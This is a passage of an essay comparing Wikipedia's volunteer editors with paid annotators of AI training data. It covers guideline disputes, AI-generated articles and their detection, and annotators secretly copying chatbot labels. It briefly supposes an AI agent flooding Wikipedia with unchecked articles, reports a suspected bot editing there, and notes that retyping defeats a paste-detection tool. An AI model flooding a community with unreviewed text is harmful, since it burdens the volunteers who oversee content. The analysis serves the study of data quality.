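An administrator of the Dutch edition also collected odd predictions on a page whose name roughly means "strange ducks in the pond", and reviewed them with other editors every week. Sometimes the model was wrong and the developers had to fix it. Sometimes the model had followed the guideline correctly, but the guideline was wrong. In other cases the model and the guideline were both right, and the discussion cleared up an editor's misunderstanding. A developer who counts every odd prediction as a model error would miss the last two cases.

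This was a single project with no comparison group, described by the people who ran it. The 80.8% measures agreement with labels made under the editors' own definitions, so it doesn't show that those definitions are good. The study also can't separate the effect of the editors' authority from the effect of having developers who listened to them. The developers might have fixed the source rule just as quickly if the editors had only been advisers.

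But the editors' authority gave the developers a reason to listen. The community had agreed to an experiment in which each editor could choose whether to see the predictions, so if the developers had ignored their objections, few editors would have used the model. Halfaker and colleagues also cite Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources and found that people are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. An employer who invites annotators to comment on a rule can ignore their comments without immediate consequences, and the annotators have to follow the rule either way.

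The editors decided what quality meant, while the developers designed the model and organised the formal checks. A company could divide the work in a similar way, although few could spend a year and a half on it, as the Dutch project did.

### The case for leaving the rules to the developer

If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of medicine, the developer has to answer for it, not an annotator who spent two weeks on the project through a subcontractor. It is therefore reasonable for the developer to have the final say over the rules. Annotators also have interests of their own, such as wanting rules that make their tasks quicker, and the public has not chosen them to decide how a chatbot should behave. Wikipedia editors, by contrast, have to live with the consequences of the rules they write.

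A hierarchy can also apply one specification to everyone. Suppose a developer wants short answers, and annotators choose the shorter one 90% of the time. The reward model fits these labels best when it scores the shorter answer ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2 points, higher. If half the annotators instead decide that long answers are better and choose the longer one 90% of the time, the labels split evenly, the difference in scores falls to zero, and the reward model learns no preference about length, even from many careful judgements. Annotators could avoid this by voting on a common rule, but a manager can set one more quickly.

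Real hierarchies are often less consistent than that. One fact-checker told the Communications Workers of America about instructions that were revised three or four times in quick succession, wasting hundreds of hours. She guessed that poor instructions caused three quarters of all unusable work. This is one person's estimate, but inconsistent rules do the same damage whether they come from above or below.

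Some material has to stay private. After her first project ended, Katya rated conversations in which people in Malaysia and Vietnam seemed to be practising their English, and they are unlikely to want those on a public talk page. People could also use a public log of borderline decisions about weapons to learn how to get round the rules. These are good reasons to keep records from the public, but weaker reasons to keep them from other annotators on the same project, who have signed the same agreements and see similar material every day.

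Pay also brings in people whom volunteer projects miss. Many workers in the unions' survey valued working from home at hours they chose, and 34% reported a disability. Some could not do an ordinary job because of illness or caring duties. A developer that relied on volunteers would lose many of these workers, along with anyone with the right expertise who can't afford to work unpaid.

These arguments justify giving the developer the last word, but not denying annotators a way to object or rejecting their objections without giving a reason.

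### An annotator who thinks a guideline rewards wrong answers

Suppose annotators have a guideline to mark down answers that hedge. An annotator compares two answers about the date of a battle. One gives 1645 without qualification, and the other says it was probably 1644, though some accounts differ. She finds a history book that gives 1644 and mentions the disagreement, but under the guideline she should still choose the first answer, even though it is wrong.

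In 2023, people who rated Google's Bard chatbot had instructions to judge answers from "current knowledge or quick web search" without a rigorous fact check, according to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*. One training example was about doses of a blood pressure drug. A rater who can't check an answer properly is likely to be swayed by how confident it sounds.

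With a Wikipedia editor's powers, the annotator could choose the second answer, cite the book and search the other labels for similar cases. She might find 30 and take them to the page where annotators discuss the guideline, much as Wikibench's participants discussed their definition of "damaging". Somebody might reply that the rule exists because users hated answers full of pointless warnings. The group could then agree to mark down hedging only where the evidence is clear. But the discussion could also go unresolved, as about a third of Wikipedia's formal requests for comment do, or the people who wrote the rule could keep arguing until she gave up.

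In a typical paid project, she sees only her own comparisons and has a few minutes for each. If she chooses the second answer, a reviewer may overturn her label, which will lower her score. She will also fail any calibration questions that follow the same guideline. She can leave a comment, but she may not hear back, and the project may close before anyone reads it. Her safest choice is 1645. If every annotator chooses it, they will agree perfectly, and the developer will take their agreement as a sign of good data.

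A developer could avoid this and still keep control of the rules. The annotator would follow the guideline, tick a box to say she thinks it gives the wrong result here, and cite the book. Objecting would not lower her score. Once several people had objected to the same rule, the employee responsible for it would have to investigate and post a reply within the project.

The investigation could be fairly small. Say the dataset has 100,000 comparisons, and the annotators' written reasons show that the hedging rule decided 5,000 of them. The developer has people check the facts in a random 200 of these, which takes 50 hours at 15 minutes each. If the confident answer is wrong in 40, the rule has probably produced between 700 and 1,300 labels that favour a false answer. The developer could leave all 5,000 out of the next reward model's training data while annotators relabel them under a better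 rule, which would take about 1,250 hours.

If the check instead found only two wrong answers in the 200, the annotator would have been right about the battle but mostly wrong about the rule. The developer could keep the rule and add an exception for disputed facts. The annotator would still know why the rule stayed, as would the next person who objected to it.

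## Machine-written text in volunteer and paid work

An annotator with a few minutes to choose between 1644 and 1645 can also paste both answers into a chatbot and submit whichever one it picks. A Wikipedia editor can have a chatbot write the whole article about the battle. Until recently, volunteer and paid projects could both assume that a contribution had taken somebody some effort. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal social contract in which editors put significant work into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. A developer who pays for half an hour of an expert's judgement likewise assumes that the expert spent half an hour on the answer.

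The effort of writing used to limit how much bad text one person could post, and it helped editors decide whom to trust. Sage Ross of Wiki Education, which helps universities set Wikipedia editing as coursework, says editors used to judge strangers by whether their writing was coherent and showed some familiarity with the subject. A chatbot can make anyone's writing look like that. Ross added that promoters once had to work to imitate Wikipedia's neutral tone but no longer do, according to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026).

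### Twelve checkers for every poster

Suppose an article takes three hours to write and one hour to check. One checker can then keep up with three writers. If a chatbot produces the article in five minutes and checking still takes an hour, one person can post twelve articles in the time it takes to check one. In general,

checkers needed per poster = time to check / time to write

which is 60 / 5, or twelve.

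Software that runs without a person makes this worse. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles on English Wikipedia and edited others in early March 2026. An AI agent that posted one article every five minutes could post 288 a day. If each article took an hour to check and each volunteer had two hours a day, checking them all would take 144 volunteers. TomWikiAssist did nothing on that scale, and editors would block an account long before it posted that much, but they would still have to deal with whatever it had already posted.

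Checkers can save time by stopping at the first serious fault. If four articles in five have a fault that takes five minutes to find, and the fifth needs the full hour, the average check takes 16 minutes and each poster keeps about three checkers busy instead of twelve. English Wikipedia formally adopted this kind of shortcut in August 2025, when it let editors nominate suspected AI articles for speedy deletion, which skips the usual discussion. One reviewer who supported the change complained of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts", according to *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*.

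### What the cleanup project looks for

The volunteers who specialise in this work belong to WikiProject AI Cleanup, which began in December 2023 after several editors noticed the same writing patterns in odd new articles. Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder and doctoral student in AI, described the project in an interview with Eliza Strickland, which IEEE Spectrum published in October 2026 as *How Wikipedia's Editors Keep the Online Encyclopedia Human-Written*. Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026) summarises the interview in French.

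The early signs of machine-written text were easy to spot, such as the phrase "stands as a testament" or a closing section on why the subject matters. By 2025 editors were looking for patterns in sentence structure, such as too many lists of three. No single sign proves that a machine wrote the text, but several together are stronger evidence. Editors also look at behaviour. Someone who posts five articles of several thousand words each in five minutes has almost certainly not written them.

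Made-up references have become rarer because chatbots can now search for real ones. The most common fault is now a real source that does not support the sentence. Yam News's *維基百科志工清理AI文章* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the project, gives the example of an article about the beetle *Estola albosignata* that cited a real French source about a different species.

People are fairly good at recognising AI text, but they can still wrongly flag many human-written articles. The WikiProject AI Cleanup guide cites research in which heavy users of language models identified AI articles correctly about 90% of the time. Suppose such a person reads 100 new articles, 15 of them written by a chatbot, and is right 90% of the time about both kinds. She will flag 13 or 14 of the AI articles and eight or nine of the 85 that people wrote, so nearly two in five of her flags will be wrong.

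English Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models notes that some people write rather like chatbots, and it requires more evidence than style before anyone imposes sanctions. Yam News reports that speedy deletion requires clear traces of machine generation, such as a leftover chatbot reply or references that don't exist. A high detector score is not enough. An administrator decides, and the article's creator can object on the talk page or ask for a review afterwards.

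### The March 2026 guideline

On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors accepted a guideline that prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content. The earlier guideline had banned only using them to write new articles from scratch. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an explanation that administrators' reports were increasingly about language models and that editors "were being overwhelmed". According to Adair, more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and overwhelmingly supported the change.

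There are two exceptions. The version of the guideline that Adair quoted on 23 March let editors ask a language model for "refinements" to their own writing. Four days later, Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted a narrower version that allows only "basic copyedits". The editor must review the suggestions, and the model may not add content. Editors may also use a model to translate an article from another language edition. Under Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation, they must know both languages well enough to confirm the translation is accurate, and must check the original article's sources, a condition that would have kept much of the bad translation out of the small editions. Yam News found both exceptions still in place on 22 October. Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted similar rules in May, according to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати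 статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026).

The guideline departs from Wikipedia's usual practice, since the verifiability rule requires sources to support the text regardless of who or what wrote it. An accurate, properly sourced article now breaks the rules if a chatbot wrote it. The best argument for the guideline is that editors can't tell which AI articles are accurate without spending the hour it takes to check each one, so accepting the good ones means checking all of them.

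Enforcement is harder because a careful user can remove the obvious signs. The guideline probably works best on people who would follow a rule if they knew about it, and the Wikimedia Foundation now tries to tell them while they are editing. Since 24 September 2026, English Wikipedia's visual editor has by default warned people who paste a long enough passage from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek. They can keep the text but have to give a reason. Yam News explains that the tool relies on hidden information that comes with the pasted text, so retyping the passage would defeat it.

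AI developers could also help. Lebleu told IEEE Spectrum that Claude sometimes refuses to write a Wikipedia article and cites the encyclopedia's rules. If the other large companies' chatbots did the same, they would stop many inexperienced users from generating articles, though not people who run modified open-weight models.

### How much of the new text is AI-generated

Lebleu worked with Pangram, which sells AI detection software, to estimate the scale of the problem. Pangram's detector flagged about 20% of English Wikipedia's new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15% to 16% in early 2026. These figures come from a summary that Le Fil IA's AI agents wrote and published without human review. They cover new pages that editors had not finished sorting, so the share of AI text in Wikipedia as a whole must be far lower.

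A detector can flag a person's writing, which is a false positive, or miss text from a chatbot. Le Fil IA reports that Pangram produced no false positives on text from before ChatGPT. Wiki Education ran years of students' work through the detector and also got no hits from before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. As a rule of thumb, after *n* human texts without a mistake, the true rate of false positives could still be as high as 3/*n*, or 0.3% for 1,000 texts. An error that small would hardly change an estimate of 20%. But people who have read chatbots' prose for three years may have picked up some of its habits, and tests on older text can't show whether the detector flags their writing. It may also flag translations that the guideline allows.

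Le Fil IA gives no figure for how much AI text Pangram misses. If false positives are negligible, then

true share = share flagged / share of AI text that the detector catches

If Pangram detected 80% of AI text in late 2025, the 20% it flagged implies a true share of 25%. If newer models wrote more naturally and Pangram detected only 62% a few months later, it would have flagged 15.5% even though the true share hadn't changed. The decline could reflect stricter rules or better chatbots, and it isn't possible to tell which from Lebleu's figures. The March guideline is unlikely to explain much of the decline because it came so late in the period.

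Pangram flagged a much smaller share of the articles that Wiki Education's own participants had created since 2022. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, the organisation's 2025 review, gives the figure as 178 of 3,078, or about 6%. Some of the 3,078 articles are older than ChatGPT, and the participants had instructors. One instructor found that some flags on students' work came from AI text already in the articles they were editing. A developer who uses a snapshot of Wikipedia as a sample of human writing will collect such passages too.

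Machine-written text also reaches Wikipedia through its sources. The French news site Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. More than 30,000 references and footnotes on Wikipedia lead to 2,187 of them, according to LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026). That averages only about 14 per site, so most of these sites would never cause enough argument to reach a list like English Wikipedia's perennial sources. People can also use chatbots to create new sites faster than volunteers can discuss them.

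### How often annotators use chatbots

In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues asked a few dozen workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise the abstracts of medical papers. The researchers used the workers' keystrokes and a detector trained for the task to estimate that between 33% and 46% had used a language model. This became the standard figure for AI use in crowd work, but the sample was small and chatbots are particularly good at summarising. The estimate in a larger follow-up was about 30%. Asking people not to use a model and blocking copy and paste cut that roughly in half.

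A survey published in 2025 by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero gave a similar figure by a different method. On a website that recruits people for research, 34% of participants said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. Others may have done so without admitting it. We can't infer from these survey participants how many contractors use a chatbot to choose the better of two answers. Contractors would save less time by doing so than someone who has to write an essay, but a single click also leaves much less evidence that a chatbot was used.

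The public evidence for work on current chatbots is mostly anecdotal. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than 10,000 people. Two said that people had lost their places for using AI. One contractor said it happened "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, which could mean 1% or 30%. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one.

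Reviewers on these projects have to catch AI use without detection software, which their instructions forbid as unreliable. The instructions also forbid reviewers to use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. Reviewers look for repeated words, certain punctuation and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. Wikipedia's volunteers do much the same, but these reviewers must not tell annotators why they suspect them, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

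### Why a contractor has more reason to hide it

A contractor who is paid $10 for a task that takes half an hour to do honestly earns $20 an hour. If she uses a chatbot and finishes in five minutes, she earns $120 an hour. If each task done this way carries a 2% chance that a reviewer will catch her and end her contract, she will complete about 50 tasks on average before losing it, and earn about $500 in just over four hours. Honest work would take 25 hours to earn the same amount. Losing the contract is a weak threat if the project may close without notice in two weeks anyway.

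Good pay alone doesn't remove the temptation to use a chatbot. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) mentions reported rates above $50 an hour on some assignments. Paying by the hour helps more, because contractors don't earn extra by finishing early, but a contractor with 15 minutes to check 500 words still has a reason to use one.

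Wikipedia's editors earn nothing per article. Some want to promote a company or build up a record, and many probably think they are helping. When an editor spots an AI passage, she can search the account's public history for others, and she has a reason to, since she and her fellow volunteers will otherwise have to clean up the rest. An annotator can't see her colleagues' past work and gains nothing by reporting them. The annotators Cox describes do ask each other on Slack whether a piece of text is AI, and the answer is usually yes, so they seem willing to look.

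Wikipedia also publishes its list of signs of AI writing, which anyone can use to disguise a chatbot's prose. An editor who misses the signs can still check whether the cited source supports the text. The firms risk more by publishing their lists, since a preference label often has nothing comparable to check. But keeping the signs secret makes it harder for wrongly accused contractors to defend themselves. If a fifth of 10,000 contractors used AI, and reviewers judged everyone with 90% accuracy, they would accuse 800 who had not. Contractors who don't know why a reviewer suspects them can't easily show that the reviewer is wrong. A firm could share the reasons only with a second reviewer who hears the appeal.

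Developers can catch annotators who rely on chatbots by including calibration questions that popular chatbots are known to get wrong but a careful person with a book gets right. This method doesn't require detectors or secret clues about style. The questions become less effective as models improve, so someone has to keep finding new ones.

### What a copied label no longer tells the developer

Developers collect human feedback partly to catch their model's mistakes. If the model wrongly dates the battle to 1645, and the annotator asks the same model which answer is right, her label will confirm the error, and the developer will have paid for a label that only repeats the model's answer.

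A moderate share of labels copied from a chatbot can reverse which answer a reward model scores higher. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A and the chatbot always picks B. With only human labels, the reward model would score A about 0.85 points higher. If 40% of the labels come from the chatbot, A gets 42% of the labels (0.6 × 0.7), and the reward model would score B about 0.32 points higher.

This can happen even when annotators don't cheat. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), crowd workers labeled quotations from public conversations, mainly about health and vaccines in New York, with themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people judged each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw a language model's suggestions, which they could accept or ignore. The experiment involved 410 people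 and more than 7,000 annotations.

The workers' majority vote matched only 40% of GPT-4's labels when they saw no suggestions, but 81% to 87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions. When the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance, all five workers chose 38% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 8% without suggestions. A developer who looked only at agreement would think the data had improved. Workers who saw suggestions also felt more confident, but they were no faster.

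Schroeder and colleagues then used both sets of labels to grade GPT-4, on a scale where 1 means no missed or false labels. It scored 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against the labels it had influenced. People applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to four quotations when they worked alone and to 19 when they saw GPT-4's suggestions, so a health department could have drawn quite different conclusions about why people got vaccinated. The effect might be smaller for experts, or for questions with clearer answers.

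Using a different company's model as the second judge only partly solves the problem. GPT-4 and Meta's Llama scored 0.47 and 0.44 for agreement with independent human labels, but 0.62 for agreement with each other. The two models evidently shared some tendencies that the human labelers did not.

### When the model is the better judge

A model may now judge some things better than the annotator would. Schroeder and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which ChatGPT outperformed crowd workers at labelling text, and models have improved enormously since then. In the experiments described earlier, AI annotators with a fact-checking tool also beat human annotators on long factual answers. A chatbot's labels would also be better than careless human ones. Another contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one.

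This is a good argument for using models as judges, but a poor one for annotators doing it in secret. Take questions with two possible answers, a model that is right 90% of the time and a person who is right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. If the person copies the model, the two always agree and are wrong on 10% of the questions, with nothing to show which. If she works alone, they disagree on 26%:

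0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26

Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of questions and a human judge on 20%. The developer can send the questions on which they disagree to an expert. If the judge's mistakes are independent of the model's, both are wrong on only 2% of questions (0.1 × 0.2), and only those errors go unnoticed. The judge is therefore still worth paying. If the model is right 99% of the time, she has far fewer errors to catch, and the developer may do better to use the model openly and have people check a sample.

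Calibration questions can show which situation applies, at least where the answers are known. There is no accuracy to compare for the two poems. A model may predict very well which one most readers would prefer, but someone has to keep asking readers to check whether its predictions still hold.

### Fewer readers, and perhaps fewer editors

Chatbots may also affect who checks Wikipedia. People become editors after being readers, and a reader who gets the date of a battle from a chatbot doesn't see the article, any error in it or the edit button. Claessens (2026) writes in *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?* that AI systems draw heavily on Wikipedia without always sending back readers, contributors or revenue.

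Human traffic to Wikipedia has dropped by 8% while visits from AI bots have grown, according to InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026), a report on an interview with Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales. Wales called the drop significant but not catastrophic, and pointed out that Wikipedia runs on donations and doesn't depend directly on traffic. He added that AI could usefully alert editors to obscure news, but that Wikipedia does not trust it to edit articles, which Kitson (2026) also reports in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*.

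So far, a loss of editors has only been predicted. McGrady's figures show the English edition holding at about 40,000 contributors, but that number would fall slowly even if fewer people joined. If 10,000 people join each year and stay for four years on average, there will be 40,000 contributors. If 8% fewer join, the total will eventually fall to 36,800, but most of the drop will take several years. The real effect could be smaller, because people who only want to look up a date may be the least likely to become editors. It could also be larger if chatbots draw away the curious readers who used to follow one link after another.

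A change would appear much sooner in the number of people who make their first edit each month than in the total. Editors would have to exclude accounts that post AI text from the count, or a large increase in chatbot articles could be mistaken for successful recruitment.
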